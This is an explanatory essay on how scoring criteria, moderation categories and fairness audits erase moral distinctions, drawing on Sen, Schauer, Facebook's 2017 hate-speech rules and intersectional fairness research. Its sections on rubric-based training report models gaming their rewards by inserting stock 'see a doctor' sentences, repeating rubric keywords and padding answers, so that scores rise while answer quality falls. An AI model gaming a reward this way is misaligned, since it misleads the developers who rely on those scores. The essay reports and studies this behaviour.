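# How the criteria used to evaluate AI systems can erase moral distinctions

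## How evaluation criteria merge cases that people judge differently

Evaluation criteria are the tests that people and programs use to score an AI system's behaviour, and that AI systems use to sort posts, answers or people's files. Content moderators use them to decide which posts to remove, and developers use them to compare models, check models for dangerous behaviour and train new ones. In all these uses, an evaluation can separate two cases only if it records some difference between them. If it records none, both get the same score, and any moral difference between them has no effect on anything that depends on the score, including the training of the next model.

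The loss is easy to miss because nothing in the results looks wrong. A moderation system that removes every post containing a certain slur applies its policy consistently, even though some of those posts are attacks and others are jokes among members of the group the slur targets.

### The basic terms

A *case* is whatever someone is judging, such as a post, a chatbot's answer, an action or a person's file. A *feature* is a property of the case that the evaluation records. A *criterion* is one test that the evaluation applies, such as "advises seeing a doctor". A *category scheme* is the set of labels, with their definitions, that a classifier or human moderator may assign, such as "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". *Annotators* are the people who label cases for training or testing.

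A *rubric* is a list of criteria with weights. An evaluator checks an answer against each criterion and adds up the weighted results. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total as r = Σ wₖ·sₖ, where sₖ is the result on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. The evaluator is usually a language model, called a *judge model*. When developers use the total in training, it is called a *reward*, and a procedure called reinforcement learning adjusts the model being trained so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reinforcement learning is one kind of *optimizer*, a process that searches for high scores. Another is generating a hundred answers and keeping the one that scores highest.

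Rubrics suit tasks where no program can verify the answer, such as giving medical advice or writing a letter of condolence. Shan and Shao cite technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that companies now use rubric-like criteria to train their main models, though the companies only partly document the practice. The alternative to a rubric is a *whole-case judgement*, in which someone judges the case as a whole without a fixed list of criteria.

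### A definition and a measure

Write f(x) for the features that an evaluation records about case x. The score depends on f(x) and on nothing else. Write J(x) for the judgement that people would reach if they looked at the whole of x. The criteria erase a distinction when there are two cases x and y such that

f(x) = f(y), but J(x) ≠ J(y).

All cases with the same recorded features form a *merged group*. An *erased distinction* is a difference between cases in one merged group that changes how people judge them morally. A better scoring formula can't recover this distinction, because any formula that takes only f as its input must give x and y the same number. If a system turns a post into a label and then the label into a score, each step may merge more cases, and no later step can separate them.

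Research on forecasting uses a similar definition. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) calls a group of inputs indistinguishable when they effectively "look the same" to every predictor in a given class, and proposes using human judgement to tell them apart. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) adds a test. If a person's forecasts correlate strongly with the real outcomes within such a group, the person has information that no predictor in the class can fully account for. J is harder to handle than a forecast because moral judgements mostly have no outcome to check them against.

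A natural measure of how much the criteria erase is the variance of J that remains inside merged groups. A standard identity splits the total variance of people's judgements into two parts:

Var(J) = Var(E[J | f]) + E[Var(J | f)]

The first term on the right measures how much the average judgement differs between merged groups, and a score can reflect those differences. The second term is the average variance within groups, which no score built on f can reflect. It equals the smallest mean squared error that such a score could achieve as an estimate of J. The second term is zero if people judge all the cases in each merged group alike.

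Rater noise also adds to this remainder. Suppose a merged group holds 100 posts, all plain attacks, and annotators mislabel one post in ten by accident. The labels then have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, even though the criteria have erased no moral distinction. To tell noise from a real distinction, evaluators need repeated ratings of the same cases.

### Two invented examples

The numbers in both of these examples are made up.

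Suppose a rule that flags any post containing a particular slur flags 100 posts. People judge 60 to be attacks and 40 to be reclaimed use, where members of the targeted group use the word among themselves. Let J be 1 for an attack and 0 for reclaimed use. All 100 posts have the same recorded feature, so they form one merged group, and the variance of J within it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The maximum variance for a yes-or-no judgement is 0.25, so within this group the rule barely separates the posts people want removed from those they would keep. A moderator who relies on the rule alone can remove all 100 posts and wrong 40 people, or leave them all up and let 60 attacks stand.

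A second feature, whether the author appears to belong to the group, could split the posts into two halves, one with 48 attacks and 2 reclaimed uses and the other with 12 attacks and 38 reclaimed uses. The remaining variance would then fall to about 0.11. The feature is imperfect and obviously reduces privacy, but it would recover more than half of what the rule had erased.

In the second example, a model is optimized against a rubric for medical answers, which includes a criterion that rewards "advises seeing a doctor". Before training, every answer meets this criterion. In 80% of the answers, the advice is a reasoned warning that names the worrying symptom and explains how soon to act. The other 20% end with a stock sentence about consulting a healthcare professional. After training, only 20% give a reasoned warning and 80% use the stock sentence, but the score on this criterion is still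 100%.

The reward favoured neither boilerplate nor reasoned warnings, so any slight advantage was enough to produce boilerplate, which is short, fits every question and is hard to get wrong. Shan and Shao describe real behaviour of this type, where a model learns to repeat a rubric's keywords, for instance by announcing that it has ensured safety, and skips the reasoning the criterion was meant to encourage. Proofs also show that, under certain conditions, strongly optimizing an incomplete objective leaves people worse off overall.

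The example also shows a weakness in the variance measure. If J is 1 for a reasoned warning and 0 for boilerplate, the variance inside the merged group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 before training and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 after it, even though the average of J fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The variance shows how much the criterion allows answers to improve or worsen without changing the score, but somebody has to read the answers to learn which happened.

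### Four places where cases merge

The designers of an evaluation can merge cases when they choose features, draw the boundaries between labels, combine several annotators' verdicts into one label, or weight and add criteria.

The choice of which features to record erases distinctions most thoroughly, because no later step can use information that was never recorded. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. A scheme that classifies only the chatbot's output gives a good explanation of volcanoes the same harmless label whether it goes to this child or to one with nothing to disclose. To find out how common such schemes are, Egal and Taskin reviewed the published definitions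 of 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. Of the 144 definitions clear enough to code, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own state or the effect on the user. None described harm that another person inflicts on the child. Even a category named "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", from a benchmark that child-safety experts helped to develop, governs what the model must not say.

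They also sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots, and none of the 30 replies contained the open follow-up question that child-interviewing practice recommends. This result fits the idea that developers don't improve what they don't measure. But the test used only five prompts and had no comparison system with the category, so it can't show that the missing category is the cause.

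Features can also be dropped after someone has thought of them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had a language model generate criteria for reviewing the documents behind company deals, and compared them with rubrics written by senior professionals. On four test tasks, the full pool of candidates covered 88% of the professionals' criteria. When a program ranked the pool without access to the professionals' rubrics, the top 60 candidates covered 35%. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a method for generating rubrics, recommends using the fewest criteria that do the job and leaving out subjective or complex ones that a simple judge model can't grade reliably. This makes scores steadier, but it also means that criteria about sincerity, context or tone, which moral judgements often depend on, are likely to be among the first cut.

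Where designers draw the line between labels also determines which cases are merged. In a scheme with the labels "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", a mildly rude post and a post just short of hate speech are both labelled "offensive". People disagree about where the line is. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three annotators each labelled under this scheme. Of the test posts on which annotators disagreed, 42.6% were split purely between "hate speech" and "offensive". The annotators had also highlighted the words that led them to their labels. Among pairs who chose different labels for these posts, 58% had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. Their disagreement therefore looks more like a difference in thresholds than carelessness.

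The usual next step is a majority vote, which merges contested cases with uncontested ones. A post that all three annotators call hate speech gets the same label as one that two call hate speech and the third calls merely offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on such labels. It was right on about 80% of the posts on which annotators had agreed and 58% of the others. When it erred on posts at the hate/offensive boundary, its average confidence was still 0.71. Some of the outvoted judgments are shared within demographic groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares models of what different groups consider unsafe with a model of the majority vote, and identifies samples that certain groups find harmful and the majority does not. Quality control can make matters worse. According to the literature review *The Consensus Trap* (2026), project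 managers have an incentive to drop annotators who dissent, because doing so raises the standard measures of annotator agreement. Not every minority vote need carry a moral insight, however, and Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split may just mean that one person misread it.

When designers weight and add criteria, the separate scores record the difference between cases, but the total loses it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that, under any weighted average of two or more qualities, one system can score higher overall than another while being worse on the quality that matters most. Suppose this critical quality has a weight of 0.2. System A fails it completely but is perfect on everything else, so it scores 0.8. System B scores 0.7 on every quality, including the critical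 one, so its total is 0.7. An optimizer that receives only the totals will select A.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this happening in training. The researchers trained a small language model on medical questions, using a weighted sum of checklist items as the reward. The model's score on a benchmark's own checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Another language model applied both sets of criteria. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. When items are summed, a reminder to drink water can earn as much credit as the correct decision about urgency, and it is far easier to produce. The researchers then regrouped the same criteria,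 word for word, so that a group earned credit only if all its criteria were met. This recovered about a third of the loss, which suggests that summing the items was part of the problem but probably not all of it.

Rubrics can also weight criteria in the wrong order. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 48 rubrics written by human experts and found that 10 gave more weight to the criteria that a panel considered less essential. The panel consisted of five expert personas played by a language model, so the result may partly reflect how that model simulates experts.

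### Why some information has to stay out

Even a good evaluation erases some distinctions. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued this in several works, including a 1977 paper. In *Information and invariance in normative choice*, Sen (1986) wrote, "Any principle of choice uses certain types of information and ignores others." One can understand and criticize a principle by asking what it rules out. For example, majority voting counts votes but does not directly consider how prosperous the voters are or how strongly they feel (Sen, 2011, *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*). Utilitarianism ranks societies by their total well-being and ignores how it is distributed, so a person whose disability makes it harder to turn income into well-being would receive less income under it (Sen, 1999, *The Possibility of Social Choice*).

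*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) sets out the mathematics of this idea, which is nearly the same as that of merged groups. Here the cases are complete descriptions of how well off each person would be in each possible state of society. An informational restriction divides these descriptions into cells, and a rule that obeys the restriction must give the same result for all the descriptions in a cell. The larger the cells, the fewer differences can affect the result. Suppose a fairly generous restriction lets a rule compare people's levels of well-being, and their gains and losses, but provides no fixed zero point. Adding the same amount to everyone's well-being in every state then leaves the result unchanged, so the rule can't distinguish a society where everybody lives in abject poverty from one where everybody has unlimited riches.

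Roberts also separates information that a theory treats as meaningless from information that is meaningful but unavailable. Similarly, designers of evaluations leave out some facts on purpose and others because nobody thought of them or could record them. Blind marking is the clearest case of deliberate exclusion. Examiners mark scripts without names, so two scripts with the same words get the same mark even if the examiner's favourite student wrote one of them. Examiners who knew the names might well have judged the scripts differently, so by the definition above, blind marking erases a distinction, as intended. Sen traces the underlying demand to judge similar cases similarly back to Kant. Meeting it requires first deciding what counts as similar, and it has force only because it forbids discrimination on anything else.

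Sen favored using broader information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes the view that evaluators should not take the shortcut of excluding many kinds of information in advance. This view is compatible with blind marking if someone can justify leaving out the names.

### What makes a distinction morally relevant

Whether erasing a distinction is a fault depends on whether the distinction was morally relevant. We can call a difference between two cases morally relevant to an evaluation if, given the evaluation's purpose, it is a reason to treat them differently that one could state openly and apply to every similar case. The same difference can therefore be relevant for one purpose and not for another. A student's illness is relevant to whether they should lose marks for handing in an essay late, but not to whether the essay is good. Similarly,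 an author's membership of a group is highly relevant to whether a post is an attack, but not to whether it contains a slur.

When people judge two cases differently, that is evidence that the difference between the cases is relevant. Someone who reads the whole case can respond to things that the designers never listed, and if many people independently separate two cases that the criteria merge, the most likely explanation is often that the criteria have missed something. But this isn't proof, because people also separate cases out of prejudice. An examiner may favour a friend, and a moderator may find the same sentence more threatening in one dialect than in another. The variance measure doesn't distinguish these prejudices from insights. If examiners favour their friends, adding names to the scripts would reduce the remaining variance but make the marking worse.

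Agreement can also mislead. Sen observes that people in lasting poverty or subjection may come to accept it, adjust their desires to what seems feasible, and take pleasure in small achievements. Two people may then report equal satisfaction although one of them is badly deprived. Few complaints or little disagreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that the criteria leave nothing out. It helps to ask people for the reason behind a judgement and check whether they stand by that reason when the identities in the case are swapped and after the people affected have responded. Statistics cannot replace this kind of moral argument.

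### Five views on what to do

People who accept all this still disagree about the remedy. Some prefer a few fixed categories, and accept that these erase some distinctions, because others can then predict and check the decisions. Some would add the missing categories. Others think the problem is who writes the categories, and would give the people being classified a say. Some would rely on judgement without a fixed list, and others would limit how hard anyone optimizes against criteria that are bound to be incomplete. They disagree about facts as much as values: what training does to a distinction that the criteria omit, whether detailed definitions lead evaluators to separate the cases, whether judges without a list notice what lists leave out, and whether anyone can find a missing distinction before training exploits it.

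## The case for few, fixed categories

Supporters of few, fixed categories can accept that any short list erases distinctions and still prefer one. Blind marking shows why someone might want an evaluator to know less. If a written category decides the outcome, two moderators in different countries should treat the same post the same way, an outsider can check whether they did, and a moderator who dislikes the author has little room to act on that dislike. Written categories also cost a company little to apply, which matters when it makes millions of decisions a day. Some decisions will be wrong, but supporters compare them with the mistakes the same moderators would make without the list.

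### Rules that people know to be wrong in some cases

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer developed the theory behind this view in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and summarized it in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). For Schauer, a rule is a generalization that stands in for a purpose. For example, lawmakers who want only responsible people to drive set a minimum age of sixteen. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well, and under-inclusive because it allows some forty-year-olds who drive badly. The lawmakers know this and deliberately merge all fifteen-year-olds into one group.

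The age limit for driving is a rule, in Schauer's sense, if officials apply it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. An official who considers that purpose and gives a careful fifteen-year-old a licence is treating the limit as a rule of thumb, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. A rule-based official treats age itself as a reason to refuse, even when refusing does nothing for road safety. Most real systems fall between these extremes.

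Schauer doesn't think fairness is enough of a reason to want officials to behave like that, though it is the obvious one. As DeCew (1994) explains in a review of the book, a rule can produce consistency by suppressing differences that matter. Predictability isn't enough either, since people can take rules seriously and still revise them.

Schauer relies more on an argument about mistakes. A police officer may believe, perhaps correctly, that wiretapping a suspect without a court order would do good in one case. But officers who are free to act on such beliefs will sometimes act on false ones. Lawmakers should therefore compare the harm done when officials follow the rule and it gives the wrong result with the harm done when these particular officials wrongly depart from it. The harm in each case is the frequency of the errors multiplied by their severity.

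A rule can win this comparison even if it does worse on some posts. Suppose a rule decides 1,000 posts and gets 40 wrong. Moderators who could make exceptions would correct 30 of those errors, but through haste or prejudice they would misjudge 50 posts that the rule had got right, leaving 60 errors in total. If all the errors are equally bad, the rule is better, despite doing worse on 30 posts. Schauer doesn't claim that rules always win, because the result depends on who the decision-makers are.

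Schauer's other main argument is that rules allocate power. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress might be right that thirty-five would better serve the aim of electing mature people, but most Americans would object that it has no authority to make this change. Similarly, a moderator who makes an unlisted exception to a hate speech policy is rewriting the policy, and the company may have good reasons to give that job to someone else.

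None of this requires absolute rules. According to Schauer, American judges usually follow a rule unless they notice a very strong reason not to, and they look only briefly for such reasons. A moderation team could do the same by letting moderators escalate obvious exceptions.

### When to fix the content, and how finely

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compares the costs of rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with those of standards, whose content an adjudicator supplies after people have acted. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. Rules typically cost more to write, but standards typically cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for the adjudicator who judges them afterwards. People are also more likely to comply when they can cheaply look up what the law requires before they act.

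Whether a rule is cheaper than a standard therefore depends on the number of cases. If the rule costs F more to write and saves s on each case, it is cheaper once there are more than F/s cases. To use invented figures, if careful drafting costs an extra $1 million and saves ten cents of a moderator's time per post, it pays for itself after 10 million posts.

Facebook's history fits this pattern. In 2017 the investigative news organization ProPublica described how Facebook's rulebook had grown. In 2008 it was a single page that ended by telling moderators to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable, which is close to a pure standard. By 2013 Dave Willner, by then head of the content policy team, had overseen a rulebook of 15,000 words. The company was expanding around the world, and its moderators had to decide each post within seconds.

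Kaplow's cost comparison supports fixing categories in advance more than it supports keeping them few. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how finely to distinguish cases and when to settle the content as separate choices. Lawmakers can write a very detailed rule in advance, and a court can apply a very crude standard afterwards. *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995) provides the case for a short list. Finer rules control behaviour better, but they take more effort to learn and apply, and some people don't learn them at all. How much this matters depends on who reads the rules. A human moderator with a few seconds per post can't consult 15,000 words. A judge model can process them every time at little cost, though audits of moderation models raise doubts about how well such models use detailed definitions.

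### What agreement between annotators shows

If fixed categories make decisions consistent, the effect should appear when people label posts. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators give their own opinions so that researchers can learn what people believe. In *prescriptive* annotation, they put their opinions aside and apply one belief, which written guidelines spell out.

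To compare the two, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to answer whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. The last column below gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

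| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Personal opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's 73.90% agreement is not much better than chance, since the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. Detailed guidelines improved agreement substantially but a short definition did not improve it, so the experiment does not support the idea that a brief policy is enough. Even a coarse category may need a long explanation before people apply it the same way.

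High agreement also doesn't show that the annotators measured the right thing. If the guidelines told them to label every post containing a certain slur as hateful, they would agree almost perfectly and mislabel every reclaimed use. Agreement may hide the problem, because annotators who set their own opinions aside don't produce the disagreements that could reveal a missing distinction. Röttger and colleagues don't claim that either method is superior, but they argue that written guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so people can challenge it. They also warn that the choice may disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people take no part in it.

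The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes the same gap in *The Limits of Data*, a 2024 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A procedure has *mechanical objectivity* if anyone who follows it gets about the same result, even if that result is inaccurate. Alcohol impairs some drivers below the legal limit of 0.08% and others only above it. The limit remains in use because anyone with a breathalyser can apply it, and nobody has found an equally repeatable test of impairment itself.

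Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter to argue that numbers and categories are easy to use in new settings because someone has removed their context. A professor's written comments on an essay may depend on what the student was attempting and on months of shared discussion. A letter grade leaves all of this out, so an employer who has never met the professor or the student can read it, and a university can average it with thousands of others. Land measurement changed in a similar way. A "hide" was the amount of land that would sustain an average family, and assessing it required someone who knew the soil, the rivers and the game. When land is measured in acres, a distant official can check the figure without that knowledge.

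Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) extends the worry to AI. According to the University of Utah's announcement of the book (2026), machine-learning programs are likely to inherit the limits of the data that institutions choose to collect. Nguyen told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, that what makes metrics powerful can't be separated from their drawbacks. If so, no list of categories will be as widely understood as a letter grade and also draw distinctions as fine as those in written comments. Defenders of fixed categories can accept this, since they wanted categories that people in different settings could understand. Nguyen calls data-based transparency a powerful tool against bias and corruption, and concedes that trust in local experts can allow corruption.

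### Separate criteria as rewards

A similar argument supports using rubrics to train models. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically uses a model trained on people's preferences to give each answer a single score. Shan and Shao give three reasons to prefer separate written criteria. A training system can generate and refine the criteria as the model improves, without outside supervision. Developers can see why an answer scored well and control which qualities earn reward.

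Suppose the average score of a medical model rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If its developers have only that score, they know that the answers earn more reward but not why. With a rubric, they might find that "advises seeing a doctor" has risen to 100% while "explains how soon to act" hasn't moved. They can then read some answers, discover that the model is adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor, and reword the criterion or change its weight. Outsiders benefit too if the developers publish the rubric. Egal and Taskin could count what safety categories cover because someone had written the definitions down, and nobody could do that with a learned score.

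This helps most when the fault lies in a criterion that exists. The scores can't reveal a criterion that nobody wrote, although a reader may notice that it is missing from the list. Shan and Shao also point out that a rubric's wording and format can affect a judge model's scores, so a criterion that looks clear to its authors may work differently in practice. A list of scores can also seem more neutral than it is. In *Objectivity Laundering*, Nguyen warns that metrics can disguise the fact that anyone made a choice. Even when every criterion is visible, developers may not look until training has already made the answers worse, as happened with the medical checklists.

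### Facebook's rule on white men and black children

A rule that Facebook used in 2017 is a hard test for this view. In June of that year, ProPublica published details of the secret documents Facebook used to train its moderators. One slide asked which of three groups the company protected from hate speech (female drivers, black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

A Facebook moderator first checked that the post contained an attack, such as a slur or a call for violence. The moderator then compared each trait that defined the targeted group with a list: race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. If every trait was on the list, Facebook deleted the attack. If any trait was missing, the group counted as a "subset", which users had much more freedom to attack. "White men" were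 therefore protected because race and sex were both on the list, while "black children" were a subset because age was not.

The rule protected a group only when every trait that defined the group was on the list of protected traits. Adding a trait to the group's definition could therefore remove protection but never create it. An attack on black people broke the rules, but the same attack on black children did not, although every black child is a black person.

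A person familiar with Facebook's decision to leave subsets out told ProPublica that groups such as female drivers hadn't seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech. But a joke about female drivers may be mostly about driving, whereas a racist attack on black children is no less racist for singling out the young. The rule treated both posts alike because each group was defined partly by a trait that wasn't on the list of protected traits.

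Facebook's rules could produce perverse results. Facebook left up a post in which Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, because the post targeted only a subset of Muslims and the rules did not protect subsets. It deleted a post by the poet Didi Delgado saying that all white people are racist, and disabled Delgado's account for seven days. The law professor Danielle Citron told ProPublica that this colour-blind approach would protect the people who least needed it.

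Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, replied that no policy produces perfect outcomes when users around the world disagree about what people should be allowed to share. A stronger defense of fixed categories is that, because the fault was in a written list, a critic could point to the missing word and the company could add it. Facebook did add age in response to the article, according to ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*. In 2026 the *Hateful conduct* policy of Meta, Facebook's parent company, still protected age when a post mentioned it together with another protected characteristic. If thousands of moderators had each decided in seconds which groups deserved protection, some would have protected black children and others wouldn't, and journalists would have had no slide to publish.

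Defenders can also point to a case in which Facebook set its rules aside. The leaked documents indicated that Donald Trump's posts proposing a ban on Muslim immigration broke the written policy, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had ordered an exemption. This discretion favoured a presidential candidate, and outsiders could recognize the favour because they could compare the decision with a written rule. Written rules also made it possible to identify mistakes. When ProPublica later asked about 49 posts that readers thought moderators had misjudged, Facebook admitted mistakes on 22 and defended 19. Because readers had selected the posts, the figures don't give an overall error rate, but they do show that moderators misapply written rules too.

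However, some of the credit for the correction belongs to the leak rather than the rule. Facebook didn't publish its moderation rules in 2017, so outsiders couldn't correct them until ProPublica obtained the documents. Facebook then fixed the example by adding age but kept the same test, so moderators could still leave up attacks on poor children, beautiful women or Indian taxi drivers. Internal examples published by The Intercept (2025) look much the same: Meta banned "Christian men are totally useless" and allowed "Mexican immigrants are trash!" Meta protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks, so describing Mexicans as immigrants apparently weakens the protection they would otherwise get for their national origin.

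Schauer's calculation also leaves out who bears the errors. It treats 40 mistakes scattered across 40 groups the same as 40 equally harmful mistakes against one group. A fixed rule tends to produce the second pattern because it fails the same people every time. The best answer for defenders of fixed rules is that prejudiced moderators also fail the same people repeatedly, and leave no document that would let anyone prove it.

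## The case for adding the missing categories

After ProPublica's article, Facebook added age to its list. Some people think this kind of repair should be general policy, so that whenever criteria merge two cases that deserve different treatment, someone names the difference, defines it and adds it to the criteria. Like the defenders of fixed categories, they want written rules that outsiders can check, but they see no reason to limit the number of rules. Their main evidence is a series of wrongs that people struggled to demonstrate because no existing category fitted them.

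### Five women against General Motors

The best-known example is an American employment case, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. Five Black women challenged a policy of laying off the most recently hired workers first. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, recounts that General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and that all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later round of layoffs. The plaintiffs argued that the policy continued the effects of past discrimination, because the company had not been hiring Black women when other workers were building up seniority.

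In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, the trial court told the Black women suing the company that it would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim, partly because General Motors had employed women for years before 1964, though Crenshaw points out that those women were white. It dismissed the race claim without deciding it and suggested that the plaintiffs join another lawsuit about race at the company, although their lawyers had already objected that this was not purely a race case. An appeals court affirmed the ruling in part. Other courts held that Black women could sue as Black women. But Crenshaw argues that under the reasoning in this case, the law protected them only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

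The judge refused the combined category because he thought that if the law recognized Black women as a class, the number of protected classes would depend only on "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", which would open "the hackneyed Pandora's box". Crenshaw replies that courts already accepted one such combination. A white man who sues for "reverse discrimination" can't show that his employer mistreats white people as a group, because white women are doing fine, or men as a group, because Black men are doing fine. His complaint is that he is mistreated as a white man. Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim because it combined race and sex.

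The court's test could detect little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply to a factory, which hires 50 white men, 50 Black men, 50 white women and no Black women. A court that asks only whether the factory hires women and whether it hires Black people would find that it does both. Comparing hiring rates by sex and by race, the same two categories, would at least raise suspicion, since the factory hires 25% of women against 50% of men, and 25% of Black applicants against 50% of white applicants. But those rates would not show that the disparity fell entirely on Black women.

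### When every single-attribute rate is 50%

Comparing approval rates by race and by gender separately can miss unfair treatment of groups defined by both. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical system that approves every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for Black people, for white people, for men and for women.

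| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The system rejects every Black woman and every white man, but an auditor who looks only at race or only at sex finds that it rejects 50% of each group.

Suppose the approval rates are a for Black men, b for white men, c for Black women and d for white women. Equal rates for the sexes require a + b = c + d, and equal rates for the races require a + c = b + d. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = c, and it follows that a = d. The two audits therefore require Black men to have the same rate as white women, and white men the same rate as Black women, but they allow any gap between a and b, from zero to 100 percentage points.

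In this example, the data included both race and sex, but the auditor's averaging hid the difference, much as a rubric's weighted total can hide a critical failure. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made the problem famous outside the courts by showing that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

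### Checking many groups at once

Kearns and colleagues respond by requiring fairness for a large collection of overlapping groups, including groups defined by combinations of traits. For each group, their test multiplies its share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. The system passes if the product stays below a chosen limit for every group. In the table, Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.125. This is far above a limit of 0.01, so the system would fail. A similar test compares false positive rates.

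The gap is multiplied by the group's share of the population because nobody can estimate the approval rate of a tiny group reliably, but this can let severe treatment of small groups pass. With the same limit, a system that approves half of all applicants could reject every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population. The product would be 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, well under the limit.

An auditor can check a huge collection of groups without listing them by trying to predict the system's decisions from people's protected traits. Suppose the system approves half of all applicants. If it treats every group in the collection alike, any prediction rule built from those groups is right half the time, no better than guessing. If a learning program does noticeably better, the people it predicts will be approved, or those it predicts will be rejected, are a group that the system treats differently.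 Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is about as hard as a learning problem known to be very difficult. No known method guarantees a quick answer in every case, even when the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no traits, though ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data.

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) independently developed multicalibration, which applies to systems that predict probabilities. A lender's predictions are *calibrated* for a group if, among the members it gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% would repay. Calibration alone still allows a lender to treat people unfairly by ignoring differences within a group. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a poor community has 100 members, of whom 20 each have a 90% chance of repaying and 80 each have a 10% chance. A lender that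 gives everyone the average score of 26% is perfectly calibrated for the community, but it turns down 20 good borrowers.

A multicalibrated predictor must be calibrated for every sufficiently large group that simple calculations on the recorded data can identify, including the good borrowers if their files distinguish them. The training method repeatedly finds a group whose predictions are off and corrects them, until it finds no more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this barely reduces accuracy, which isn't true of every fairness rule. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so requiring a genetic test to have the same false-alarm rate in both could distort its predictions. Multicalibration only requires the predictions to be accurate within each population.

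Hundreds of Meta's production models now use a multicalibration method that Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe in *MCGrad*. They argue that earlier multicalibration methods had little success in industry partly because engineers had to specify the groups by hand and often struggled to do so.

### How fast the groups multiply

The judge in the General Motors case was right that combining protected traits produces many groups. As Kearns and colleagues note, d protected traits give 2ᵈ combinations, so the eight traits on Facebook's 2017 list give 256, even if traits like religion and nationality are each counted as having only two values. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which give 2,520 groups. If 10,000 people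 filled in the survey and were spread evenly across the groups, each group would have about four members.

Real audits have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested an ordinary classifier on about 221 subgroups in one dataset and found statistically significant unfairness in about 61 of them, even after correcting for the number of tests. That is a good reason to check subgroups. But the paper's credit-risk dataset had only about 53 training examples per subgroup, about 12 of them with the positive label. If the true rate in a group is 50%, an estimate from 12 cases will typically be off by about 14 percentage points by chance alone.

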